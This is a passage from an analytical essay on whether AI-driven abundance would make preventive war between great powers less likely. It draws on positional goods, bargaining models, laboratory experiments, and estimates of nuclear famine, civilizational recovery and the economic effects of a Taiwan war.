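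In *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026), Jens Jørund Tyssedal, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, rejects the idea that AI can end scarcity. Rendall and colleagues cite the article as a contrast to the more hopeful views of Drexler and of MacAskill and Moorhouse. The concept of a positional good, which the economist Fred Hirsch introduced in 1976, helps explain Tyssedal's objection. In *What is a positional good?* (2025), Tyssedal takes Hirsch to mean a scarce good whose supply can't be increased, or can barely be increased, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Hirsch's examples include beautiful landscapes, paintings by old masters, status symbols and leadership jobs.

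Some of these goods, such as natural coastline, are physically scarce, and no factory can make more of them. Others, such as status symbols, are scarce for social reasons, because they lose their value if everyone has one. Hirsch also thought that people enjoy shared leadership less than leading alone. If the same is true of states, two great powers might each value joint leadership of a rich world less than half as much as sole leadership.

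Growth can make competition for such goods worse. In Hirsch's account, people who have enough food, clothing and shelter begin to want things that growth cannot supply to everyone. Access to those things depends on being ahead of others in something such as income or qualifications, so everyone works harder to get ahead. People care less about who gets how much while growth makes nearly everyone better off, but disputes over distribution return once they compete mainly for positional goods. Hirsch feared that these disputes would "displace Smithian harmony by Hobbesian strife". He was writing about people in rich societies, so applying the idea to states is an extrapolation, but a small one for military or political leadership, where only one state can be first.

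Economists expect other kinds of scarcity to last too. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that AI will make knowledge and many cognitive services much cheaper, while land, energy, physical resources and human time stay limited. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expects land to become more valuable as the rest of the economy grows. This matters for territorial disputes such as those in the South China Sea. Drexler says in the talk that fighting over resources there would look absurd in a future of great abundance, and AI may well make the sea's oil and fish unimportant. But a government may also want the location for military reasons or national pride, and AI cannot reproduce a location.

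Drexler could reply that the abundance argument doesn't require scarcity to end. Korinek notes that economists normally call a good scarce whenever its price is above zero, and by that definition today's rich countries have many scarce goods that nobody fights over. Peace requires only that a state value the growth a war would put at risk more than the scarce goods it could seize.

Suppose the two sides in the earlier example, which each hold 0.5, also value being clearly first as much as a tenfold increase in wealth, or 2.30 units. A successful grab now brings both the larger share and first place. Under logarithmic utility, each side would accept a risk of failure of up to 88 percent when V is 1.5, 30 percent when V is 1,000 and 17 percent when V is a million. The desire for rank makes a grab much more tempting at every level of wealth, but greater wealth still reduces the temptation because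 the growth at risk eventually outweighs the fixed value of winning.

With bounded utility, the reply is weaker. Suppose being first is worth half as much as everything that further wealth could add. The acceptable risk then never falls below a third, however large V becomes. Once a state has nearly all the wealth it can use, more growth adds little to what it could lose, and rank is still worth competing for. Drexler counts the satiation of desires as a reason to expect goals to align. Satiation does reduce greed for wealth, but it also means that more wealth does less to dissuade a state that wants to be first from going to war.

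Drexler's second reply is that growth could leave existing ranks unchanged. In the talk's example, billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the world's poorest people stay at the bottom but own orbital spacecraft. The essay similarly argues that large differences in wealth are compatible with high living standards for everyone, and that a vast increase in resources can reduce the importance of status "to some degree". This could satisfy states that accept their present rank, but it would not help if two states both expect to be first, or if AI threatens to change the order. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 Donald Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such statements are only weak evidence that American leaders value rank for its own sake, since a leader might want to win for the sake of wealth or security.

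Tyssedal's account of Hirsch also leaves some room for agreement between rival states. Competition for positional goods tends to waste effort, as when more applicants stay in education for extra years to compete for the same number of jobs. Two states could spend a large part of their new wealth trying to overtake each other and end up ranked as they were before. Both would gain from an agreement to limit the contest, even though it could not make both first. Tyssedal adds that competition is not exactly zero-sum when supply is only nearly fixed. The supply of international leadership may be partly like this, since one state could lead in one region or technology and its rival in another.

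Security is harder to separate from rank. Drexler's talk suggests that people object to others having great resources and security because those others tend to use them at everyone else's expense. A state may therefore want to be first mainly because it fears what a stronger rival would do. Drexler hopes that advanced technology will allow defenses that cannot be used to attack. Such defenses would offer a way out of the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive preparations look aggressive to the other and lead to an arms race. If they worked, a state could be much poorer than its rival without being at its mercy. Drexler calls complete defensive stability realistic, but he acknowledged in 2018 that policymakers did not find it credible, so a leader deciding whether to attack will probably not count on it.

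If a government values survival above everything else, V may not directly affect its decision. Suppose its leaders believe the state has a 60 percent chance of surviving as an independent country if its rival becomes dominant, and a 40 percent chance of surviving a preventive war. They should wait, whether the future is worth twice the present or a million times as much. If the chances are reversed, they should attack, again regardless of V. Abundance could affect their decision only indirectly, for instance by making the rival less interested in the state's territory or by paying for better defenses.

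## Accounting for gains that come later

If AI makes the economy vastly richer only after some years, a state that fears a rival's rise has to compare a modest economy now with a rich one later. As a result, the increase in wealth no longer cancels out of Powell's condition for war.

### How repeated dealings keep the peace

The "shadow of the future" is political scientists' term for how much later payoffs count in a decision made now. Many expect a long shadow to encourage cooperation, and the usual argument relies on a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states each gain 3 a year while both honor an agreement and 1 a year if both ignore it. A state that cheats while the other complies gets 5 that year and leaves the other with nothing. If they will never deal with each other again, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If they deal with each other every year,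 each can respond to cheating by never cooperating again. A state that cheats then gets 2 more that year but 2 less in every later year, so it does at least as well by honoring the agreement if a payoff next year counts at least half as much as the same payoff now.

Tingley (2011) reviews the evidence for this view in *The Dark Side of the Future*. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that enemy units in the trenches of the First World War became more cooperative because they faced each other for so long. In laboratory experiments, the economist Pedro Dal Bó found that people cooperate more when they might meet again, and not only because they play more rounds. Some earlier experiments found only small effects.

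The argument assumes that a state can still retaliate after its rival cheats. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, point out that a war may eliminate the loser, which then cannot retaliate.

### How a lasting advantage reverses the result

*Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) shows that if winning today brings a lasting advantage, war becomes more likely as the future becomes more important. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a resource that yields a benefit every year. If they considered only this year, they would settle, because a war would destroy part of the benefit. But a settlement leaves both in place, so they will have the same dispute next year. A victory would put the winner in a stronger position next year, and doing better then would strengthen it further. A state that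 settles gives up its chance of this compounding advantage. If the destruction happens once and the advantage lasts, gambling on war becomes more attractive the more a state cares about later years, even if neither state is in decline or mistaken about the other.

McBride and Skaperdas add spending on arms, which the winner of a war can stop. In their experiment, two players compete for 100 points each round, and each spends 30 on arms. If they settle, each is left with 20. If they fight, the war destroys another 30 points in that round, so the winner gains 40 and the loser loses 30, an average gain of 5. In any later rounds, the winner collects all 100 points without arming and the loser gets nothing, so before the war each player can expect an average of 50 a round.

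If the game lasts only one round, settling is worth 20 and fighting is worth 5. If each round has an even chance of being followed by another, settling is worth 40 and fighting 55. If that chance is three in four, settling is worth 80 and fighting 155.

The effect of a richer future on this game depends on whether arms spending grows with the prize. Suppose the chance of another round is one in four, so that settling is worth 26.7 and fighting 21.7. If the prize and arms spending both double after the first round, settling is worth 33.3 and fighting 38.3, so the players should fight. If only the prize doubles, settling is still better by 5 points, because a larger prize adds as much to the value of peace as to the value of war. McBride and Skaperdas give a reason to expect spending to rise with the prize. When they let each side choose how much to arm, each spends in proportion to the total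 value at stake in a war.

McBride and Skaperdas also discuss the First World War, but to explain why it lasted so long. Both sides knew that trench warfare had produced a stalemate, and McBride and Skaperdas suggest that they kept fighting because they hoped for eventual dominance. The soldiers in Axelrod's account expected to keep facing the same enemy unit, whereas their governments could still hope to permanently eliminate the enemy's power.

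### A poor present and a rich future

Late gains also matter when one side is in decline, as in Powell's model. Let the present period be worth 1 and each later period be worth V. With a discount factor of δ, the later periods together are worth F = δV/(1 − δ) today. War destroys the same fraction d of the present and the future.

By attacking now, the declining state can expect (1 − p)(1 − d)(1 + F). The most that the rising state can credibly offer is everything except what it could secure by fighting next period, or 1 + F − p′(1 − d)F. The declining state attacks if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

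fp′ − p > d/(1 − d), where f = F/(1 + F)

Here f is the fraction of all the value, present and future, that lies in the future. When V is 1, f equals δ and the condition is the same as Powell's. As V grows, f approaches 1 and the condition approaches

p′ − p > d/(1 − d)

An extremely patient state would face the same condition in a world without growth, because its δ would be close to 1. Growth therefore has the same effect as greater patience, making the future more important even if no one's attitude toward it changes.

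Suppose the rising state's chance of winning will jump from p = 0.5 to p′ = 0.9, δ is 0.9, and a war would destroy a quarter of everything (d = 0.25). Then d/(1 − d) is 0.333. When V is 1, peace holds because fp′ − p is only 0.31. Peace fails once V exceeds about 1.39.

| Value of each later period (V) | Declining state's value from attacking now | Rising state's best credible offer |
|---|---|---|
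| 1 | 3.75 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 7.13 | 6.85 |
| 10 | 34.1 | 30.3 |
| 100 | 338 | 294 |
| 1,000 | 3,375 | 2,926 |

Peace fails because today's resources become too small to compensate the declining state. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 37.5 percent of everything. If it waits, the rising state can credibly leave it only 32.5 percent of the future, because the rising state could take the other 67.5 percent by force. The rising state has to make up the difference, 5 percent of the future, out of today's benefit. Handing over all of that benefit gives the declining state 0.625 more of it than fighting would be expected to. This covers 5 percent of the future when V is 1, but not when V is 2, and it covers almost none of it when V is 1,000.

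The example is close to the boundary between peace and war, so it makes growth look more dangerous than it often would be. Growth can raise f only from δ to 1. The declining state attacks if a war would destroy less than about 24 percent of the total when V is 1, or less than about 29 percent when V is a million. Growth changes its decision only if the share destroyed would fall between those two figures.

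The range is much wider for impatient leaders. If δ is 0.5, the declining state would never attack without growth, even if a war destroyed nothing. But with growth and d at a quarter, it attacks once V exceeds 12.5. Tingley quotes scholars who argue that democratic leaders tend to have short time horizons, which reduces their incentive to use force against future threats. A large enough gain from AI could outweigh that restraint if it came soon enough for those leaders to care about it.

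Borrowing might allow the rising state to pay more. McBride and Skaperdas note that a decline in power causes war only if compensation is limited, and that a state able to borrow against the future could avoid such a war. With V at 2, the rising state is short by about 28 percent of what the two states divide today, which it might be able to borrow. With V at 10, the shortfall is nearly four times what they divide today. With V at 1,000, it is about 450 times that amount, more than any lender could supply out of today's economy. A lender would also need some way to make the rising state repay once it was dominant.

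### Whether wealth or power comes first

In the example, the rising state becomes stronger just as the wealth arrives. If the wealth instead arrives next period and power shifts one period after that, the rising state can hand over a full period of the new wealth while the declining state is still strong enough to fight for it. With V at 1,000, the rising state's best credible offer increases from 2,926 to 3,534, which is more than the 3,375 the declining state could expect from attacking. With this timing, peace holds at every V.

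The order in which AI's effects arrive may therefore matter as much as their size. If AI transforms medicine and industry before it changes the military balance, the leading country will have substantial gains to share while its rivals can still resist it. If cyberweapons and missile defenses come first, the leading country can offer only today's resources and promises of later wealth. Drexler doesn't distinguish between these cases in his abundance argument.

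### When a war would destroy more of the future

So far the war has destroyed the same fraction of the present and the future. But a war might leave most of today's farms and houses standing while wrecking the chip factories and scientific institutions on which later growth depends. Keep the loss from the present at 25 percent and let D be the fraction of the future that would be lost, whether the war happened now or next period. At large V, the condition for an attack becomes

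p′ − p > D/(1 − D)

With the same shift in power, from 0.5 to 0.9, the declining state attacks at large V only if war would destroy less than about 29 percent of the future (D < 0.286). If D is 30 percent and V is 1,000, the rising state can credibly offer 3,331, more than the 3,150 the declining state can expect from attacking. As in Powell's original model, greater destruction both lowers the value of attacking and raises the credible offer.

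Near the threshold, a small difference in D can determine whether peace holds. If a war would destroy 28 percent of the future, peace fails once V exceeds about 8.7, but if it would destroy 30 percent, peace holds however large V becomes. No government could estimate the effects of a war that precisely, so when the expected destruction is near the threshold, the calculation can't show whether a richer future favors peace or war.

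### What happened when people played these games

In a draft of their paper, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) report the full results of the experiment with the 100-point prize. They paid 72 students at UCLA according to the points they earned. In each match, two anonymous students each chose either to split the prize or to fight, and if either chose to fight, the computer picked a winner at random. Students chose to fight 27 percent of the time when there was only one round, 63 percent when there was an even chance of another round, and 66 percent when the chance was three in four. Fights took place in 49, 87 and 92 percent of matches, respectively.

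The increase from one round to an uncertain number of rounds is large and appeared in all three sessions. The small increase from 63 to 66 percent is not statistically significant, but a player maximizing average earnings would fight in both cases. The experiment fixed the settlement at an equal split, so it did not test whether the players could have avoided a fight by bargaining.

Tingley's experiment included bargaining and a shift in power. One player proposed how to divide a resource, and the other could accept or fight for all of it. The second player's chance of winning a fight was 70 percent in the first round and 30 percent after that. Fighting cost each player a fifth of one round's resource. The chance of another round was always 30 percent for one group of 36 students and 70 percent for another 36. If players cared only about their average earnings, the first group should have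 avoided war, with the first player offering the second 73 percent of the resource in the opening round. In the second group, the second player should have rejected every opening offer.

After playing everyone else in their session once, students repeated the same series of matches. In this second series, they rejected 51 percent of opening offers when the future was short and 63 percent when it was long. That difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.08), and some of the rejected offers were poor. Among offers of at least 70 percent of the resource, the rejection rates were 35 and 61 percent, a much clearer difference. Both groups' choices were still far from those that would have maximized their earnings.

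In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2017) used laboratory experiments to separate the two main rational explanations for war, the commitment problem and private information. The commitment problem made conflict much more common. Private information made no significant difference when power was going to shift. This supports treating the commitment problem as a cause of war in its own right, not just as something that makes misjudgments more dangerous.

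### What makes preventive war less common in the laboratory

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) report the most detailed experiment in *Preventive Wars*, a University of Nottingham discussion paper. They recruited 470 students at Nanjing Audit University for seven versions of a game with two stages, each worth 10 tokens. In each stage, a rising player offered some of the tokens to a declining player, who either accepted or fought for all 20. In the basic version, the declining player had an 80 percent chance of winning a fight in the first stage and 30 percent in the second, and each side lost 5 tokens by fighting. Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 in that stage and had no reason to offer anything in the second.

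| Version of the game | Best choice for players who care only about average earnings | Rounds with a preventive war |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | War | 57% |
| Declining player's first chance cut to 70 percent | Peace | 41% |
| Rising player can make a binding promise | Peace | 44% |
| Players can exchange messages | War | 29% |
| Same two players meet in all 20 rounds | War | 37% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | Peace | 27% |
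| Fighting costs 1 token each | War | 72% |

The cost of fighting had the largest effect. When the rising player offered everything available in the first stage, the declining player attacked 8 percent of the time if fighting cost 9 tokens and 65 percent of the time if it cost 1 token.

Binding promises reduced war less than they should have, partly because many rising players did not promise enough. An offer had to total 11 tokens to match the value of fighting, and 42 percent of the rising players' offers fell short. The declining player attacked after 60 percent of the inadequate offers and 32 percent of the adequate ones. Letting players exchange messages reduced war more than binding promises did, even though the messages were not binding. It seems to have helped players agree on an equal division, either by sharing each stage equally or by giving one stage to each player.

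Repeated meetings made war less common in this experiment, whereas a longer future made it more common in the other two. The results probably differ because war in this experiment ended only the current round. The loser returned in the next round with the same strength as before and could punish a greedy rival, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the other two games, the loser got nothing for the rest of the match. A war over AI might fit either pattern, depending on whether the loser could rebuild.

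Abbink and colleagues did not vary the size of the second stage. But they note that if a second-stage fight had left the first-stage division in place, a preventive war would have made sense only if the future prize were large enough or the players patient enough, so growth and patience are interchangeable there too.

### An experiment with a growing prize

Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025), in *War and Peace*, did vary growth. Two players shared a prize in each of 21 periods unless one challenged the other. A challenge shrank that period's prize and divided what was left according to the players' strength. One player's strength rose steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 while the other's fell from 0.8 to 0.2. The prize grew from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens in one version, fell from 30,000 to 10,000 in another, and stayed at 20,000 in a third, so the total available over all periods was the same in each.

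Players who cared only about their earnings should have behaved identically in all three versions, with the stronger player challenging in the first eight and last eight periods. But conflict was least common when the prize was growing and most common when it was shrinking. Jiang and colleagues explain this by players' discomfort with challenging someone and their tendency to return good treatment. They also surveyed 813 Americans, who thought conflict between the United States and China would be more likely if the world economy slowed than if it grew.

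This is the best experimental support for the view that growth favors peace, but it leaves out the motive for preventive war. Winning a challenge affected only the current period's prize, not the rival's rise. The declining player also had its greatest military advantage early, when a growing prize was still small, so it had less to gain from an early challenge. The survey measured what people expect, which may differ from what governments would do. Still, the results suggest that good prospects can make people less aggressive for reasons the formal models omit. If leaders respond the same way, the growing-future calculation overstates the danger.

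### From students to states

This is hard to test with historical data because nobody can measure how much leaders valued the future, a complaint Tingley cites from several scholars of preventive war. In an experiment, the researcher can set the exact chance of another round and tell both players every probability and cost. When conflict then rises with the importance of the future, private information about the odds can't be the cause, and the effect is evidence that ordinary people respond to the incentive in the formal models. The experiments are much less informative about how strongly a government would respond.

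The conflict rates are even harder to apply to states. In the Nanjing experiment, 41 percent of rounds ended in a preventive war when the declining player could have earned more on average from peace. Abbink and colleagues found that some players attacked because they insisted on a fair division, and others may have enjoyed the gamble. The result does not mean that two nuclear powers in a similar position would have a 41 percent chance of war.

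The students in Nanjing earned about $10 on average and could lose at most a few yuan in a round. Such small stakes can be defended because the formal models depend on the ratios between payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by a billion changes nothing for players who value money linearly. But leaders may become much more cautious when a defeat could kill millions of people or end their state. McBride and Skaperdas gave their students 240 points in advance so that nobody could go bankrupt. Governments have no such protection, and one afraid of losing everything might refuse a gamble that these students accepted. It might also take a desperate gamble if it thought peace would ruin it.

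A government can also spend weeks arguing over intelligence reports and can consult its allies, while the students made their choices alone and within minutes. Tingley sees no clear reason for experienced officials to respond to a longer future in the opposite way, and suggests that they might follow the logic of the game sooner. In the experiment, the effect of a longer future was stronger once the students had some practice.

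None of these experiments combines a growing prize with a war that leaves the winner permanently ahead, a situation that AI could create. Lu Dong and Lingbo Huang, two of the researchers behind the Nanjing study, planned an experiment in March 2026 that comes closer. In their design, described in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War* (Dong and Huang 2026), economic integration enlarges the total that two players can share but also speeds up the shift in power between them. The declining player can use sanctions to slow that shift. Dong and Huang expect a medium level of integration to lead to preventive war, because the shift is large and sanctions are weak. They expect a high level to keep the peace, because the rising player would have too much to lose from severe sanctions.

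## Estimating what a war would destroy

War losses enter the basic test in two places, the fixed cost c and the fraction destroyed d. Where a loss belongs depends on whether it would be larger if AI made the future ten times richer than expected. If it would, at least part of it belongs in d.

The loss of a chip factory belongs in both. Replacing the building and its machines is a fixed cost, but if AI progress stalls in the meantime, the world also loses some of the wealth AI would have produced. Deaths belong in both too, at least for a leader who cares about the people now alive.

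### Delay, lasting damage and extinction

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord plots the value humanity achieves each year as a curve over time. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve. A war can shrink that area by delaying the curve's rise, lowering the curve permanently, or cutting it off.

Suppose a rich future would last 1,000 equally valuable years. A ten-year delay would remove ten of those years, or 1 percent of the total value. A war that made every year 5 percent worse would remove 5 percent. Extinction would remove everything, so a 1 percent chance of it would remove 1 percent on average. The delay and the risk of extinction are equally bad here only because the future lasts 1,000 years.

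| Length of the rich future | Loss from a ten-year delay | Loss from a 1% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 years | 1% | 1% |
| 1 million years | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1 billion years | 0.000001% | 1% |

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, makes the same comparison for a future in which humanity settles other stars. By a conservative estimate in the paper, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concludes that for a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This is because galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is 10 million years. Existential risk here includes any outcome that would permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential, so it covers a collapse with no recovery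 as well as extinction.

The table may even overstate the loss from delay, because it holds humanity's end date fixed. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* shows that the case for speeding up progress depends on whether humanity's end would also come sooner. The same applies to delay. If a war pushed back everything by ten years, including the end, humanity would have ten more years like the present and then the same rich future, so without discounting it would lose nothing from the delay.

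### What a nuclear war would do

The largest death tolls in estimates of nuclear war come from famine. Burning cities could send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Climate, crop and fishery models give these figures for six possible wars:

| Weapons used on cities | Soot (million metric tons) | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
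|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five are wars between India and Pakistan. The last is a war that includes the United States, Russia and China, and it would leave about 80 percent of the 6.7 billion people in the model without food. These estimates assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain normally fed to livestock. If people instead ate all of the livestock grain, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even after the war that produces 47 million tons of soot.

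The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, gives reasons to treat such figures cautiously. Its largest baseline scenario involves 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the last row, and the committee considers the use of about half an arsenal more likely than the use of all of it. The committee did no modeling of its own. It found especially large uncertainties about how cities would burn and how people would respond, and each step from explosion to famine adds further uncertainty. But the toll could also be higher, since the review left out radioactive fallout and a war could involve more warheads than its baseline.

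The main scientific dispute is about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the American nuclear weapons laboratories generally do not. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in a credible first strike has influenced their judgment, but accepts that much remains unknown. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

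The answer matters for preventive war even if the victim cannot retaliate. If soot from the victim's burning cities would ruin the attacker's own harvests, even a perfectly successful first strike could have a high d. Ross reports that researchers call this "self-assured destruction".

Famine on this scale would not necessarily end humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports forecasts from a 2022 tournament that included nuclear experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 0.074 percent chance that they would cause extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The experts' medians were 8 percent and 0.55 percent.

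Dividing the second figure by the first implies that if a catastrophe of that size happened, the chance of extinction would be roughly 2 percent according to the superforecasters and 7 percent according to the experts. These are approximations, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the median of each person's ratio. Only 13 nuclear experts took part. Past accuracy gives little reason to prefer either group's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, though short-term questions are a weak test of forecasts about 2100.

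A newer survey by Open Nuclear Network (2024) and its partners asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people is by 2045. The experts' median answer was 5 percent. This helps estimate the chance of a nuclear war but not d, which depends on how much of the future would survive one. The 2022 forecasts also don't cover a collapse that leaves millions of people alive but unable to rebuild, which could be the more likely way for a war to destroy most of the future.

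### Whether civilization would recover

Humanity might recover from even an all-out nuclear war, because some people would probably survive. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes a small team's search for ways AI could cause human extinction. The team concluded that firing all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably not do it, because they could not target everyone or irradiate all farmland, and would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer adds that even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

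Restoring the human population is much easier than rebuilding an advanced economy, but a long dark age would not prove that recovery was impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who calls a collapse permanent has to explain why the survivors could never reorganize and rebuild. Survivors would need to recreate only the capacities that a viable civilization requires, not today's institutions or technology. They would have libraries, surviving machines and the knowledge that such a civilization was possible.

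Preparation could improve their chances. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models collapse and recovery with one number for how much a civilization regains and another for how long this takes. It argues that people can improve both in advance, for instance by storing essential knowledge and biological material and finding ways to make messages that distant descendants could understand. A civilization that regained 90 percent of its potential after 200 years would lose 10 percent of a million-year future to permanent damage and only about 0.02 percent to the delay.

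The argument that civilization would not recover is harder to test, because no global industrial civilization has ever collapsed. Survivors would find the most accessible coal and oil already burned, though they could salvage metal from ruined cities. The National Academies warn that failures could spread through connected supply chains, financial systems and communication networks. A second war could interrupt the recovery from the first. A war with weapons that do not yet exist could be worse than any nuclear war. A commenter on the forum post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* puts the chance of direct extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 well below 0.1 percent, but thinks a combination of future weapons, such as engineered diseases and drones that hunt survivors in bunkers, might cause extinction.

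Civilization might also recover its wealth but end up with worse institutions. Ord notes that humanity's values may become locked in at some stage of its development. If AI makes such lock-in possible, a dictatorship that emerged from the war could lower the value of everything that followed. This loss would count toward d even if the war killed relatively few people and the economy recovered within a decade.

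### Losing Taiwan's chips

A war that disrupted chip production in Taiwan could set back AI even if no nuclear weapons were used. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* overstates the effect just after a war when it says that "without these chips, there is no AI", because the chips already in data centers would keep working and researchers could keep improving software. But AI companies would find it very hard to expand or to replace chips that failed.

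Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would shrink China's economy by 11 percent and the American economy by 6.6 percent in the first year (Insurance Journal, 2026). Strategic Analysis Australia's *What a Taiwan war would mean* gives Bloomberg's figures for other economies, including falls of 40 percent in Taiwan, 23 percent in South Korea and 10.9 percent in the European Union. The Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *180 kilometers that shape the global economy* cites a worldwide cost of about $10 trillion, or nearly 10 percent of global output. Vision of Humanity estimates that a blockade would cost less, at 2.8 percent of world output in the first year.

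Most of these losses belong in c. If 1 stands for a year of today's world output, a $10 trillion loss makes c about 0.1. The effect on d comes from the delay to AI. The Pulaski Foundation expects that a long interruption could cause years of technological stagnation because advanced chip plants are so hard to replicate. It notes that even TSMC had delays and cost overruns when it built one in Arizona. A five-year delay would remove 5 percent of a rich future that lasted a century and 0.5 percent of one that lasted a thousand years. The likely delay will shrink as more advanced plants open outside Taiwan.

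The delay could do more good than harm. If five more years of safety research lowered the chance of AI causing human extinction by one percentage point, the gain would outweigh the delay in any future longer than 500 years. But a war could also make governments more willing to take risks with AI, so this benefit is uncertain. Losing Taiwan's chips would also probably hurt one side's AI projects more than the other's, which would affect the shares w and s as well as what an attack could achieve, which a later section discusses.

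### Why a high death toll is not enough

For a state that values resources linearly and expects to get little if another state dominates it, Drexler's argument about the losses from war holds only if the war would destroy a large part of the future. A war might kill a large part of the present population without doing that.

Suppose a war would kill half of the people alive today, delay a million-year future by 200 years, and carry a 2 percent chance of extinction. Counting humanity's whole future, d is only about 2 percent. Let c be 100, meaning the immediate losses are a hundred times everything the present is worth. If w is 0.5 and s is 0.1, as in earlier examples, attacking is still better than waiting once V exceeds about 256. At a V of 1,000, attacking is worth 390 and waiting is worth 100.

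Suppose instead that a war would kill few people but have a 90 percent chance of permanently ending the rich future. With the same shares, the attacker could expect 5 percent of the original future by fighting and 10 percent by waiting, so attacking would be worse than waiting for any V.

Most people would find the first result monstrous, and they can reject it without disputing the arithmetic. Ord says his framework does not cover parts of morality unrelated to the amount of value, such as rules that nobody may break. A rule against killing billions of people would rule out the attack whatever V was. The example also favors the attacker, because a state that had lost half its population could hardly count on half of the future. But the arithmetic shows that Drexler cannot rely on the horror of war alone. As V grows, a fixed loss of any size eventually becomes too small to deter a leader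 who follows the linear test. Automation may weaken that deterrent further by making wars less deadly.

The forecasts imply that extinction alone contributes perhaps 2 to 7 percent to d after a nuclear catastrophe. If the chance of a permanent collapse brought d to 15 percent, a state with a w of 0.5 would keep the peace in a very rich world only if it expected to get at least 42.5 percent of the future without fighting. If the war would also leave the attacker weak, with a w of 0.2, 17 percent would be enough. The damage to the attacker's own position may therefore discourage nuclear war more than the damage to humanity's potential does.

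### Whose future counts

All of these estimates depend on how much of the future a leader cares about. Suppose a nuclear war has a 15 percent chance of permanently ending the rich future and an 85 percent chance of delaying it by 50 years. A leader who counts only the first part of that future would get a very different d from someone who counts all of it:

| Years of the rich future that count | Fraction destroyed (d) |
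|---|---|
| 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 57.5% |
| 1,000 | 19% |
| 1 million | 15% |

A shortsighted leader underestimates the total loss from a war, but in this example sees a larger fraction of the future destroyed than a farsighted leader would, because a delay takes up more of a short future.

The same d can mean very different total losses, depending on the discount rate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) measures the future in population-years, each a year of life for a population the size of today's. The future is worth 18,967 population-years if well-being is discounted by 0.05 percent a year, but only 95 if it is discounted by 1.4 percent. A 1 percent chance of immediate extinction, which is a d of 1 percent, is therefore an expected loss of about 190 population-years at the lower rate and less than one at the higher rate.

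A leader who discounts the future will estimate a lower d when the damage comes late. Suppose a war would do little harm at first but would leave a hostile, heavily armed world with a 30 percent chance of destroying itself a century later. If every year would otherwise be equally valuable, an observer who gave equal weight to every year of a very long future would put d at nearly 30 percent. A leader with a discount rate of 1.4 percent would put it at about 7.5 percent, and one who looked only 50 years ahead would count almost none of the loss.

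Leaders may well have such short horizons. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes researcher Jason Matheny's warning that policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration, and that risk assessments rarely value future generations. This may reflect political incentives more than what people want. Ord cites experiments in which people valued distant benefits to others about as much as immediate ones.

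National loyalties can also lower d. In one modeled war between India and Pakistan, cooling reduces the food supply by less than 10 percent in those two countries but by 30 to 86 percent in nuclear powers farther north, including China, Russia and the United States. The fighting itself would devastate India and Pakistan, but a leader there who ignored harm to foreigners would leave out most of the famine. A leader who cared only whether the state survived might put d close to zero even for a war that permanently impoverished everyone else, as long as the government and its territory remained.

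A leader who cares about citizens now alive may see a much higher d than a utilitarian who counts future generations. A war that kills half the population takes away half of the future those citizens could have expected, even if the population later recovers. For such a leader, extinction differs less from other wars that kill many people. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) asks how the end of humanity differs, from one person's point of view, from that person's own death. Bostrom considers a version of utilitarianism that gives priority to existing people, and estimates that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of them, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. But he argues that if some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the far future, they could lose vastly more from either extinction or delay.

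An impartial observer also has no stake in who wins. To them, moving half of the future from one country to another gains nothing unless one of them would use it much better, so even a war with a d of 1 percent is a loss. A national leader might accept that loss, or a much larger one, to avoid being dominated.

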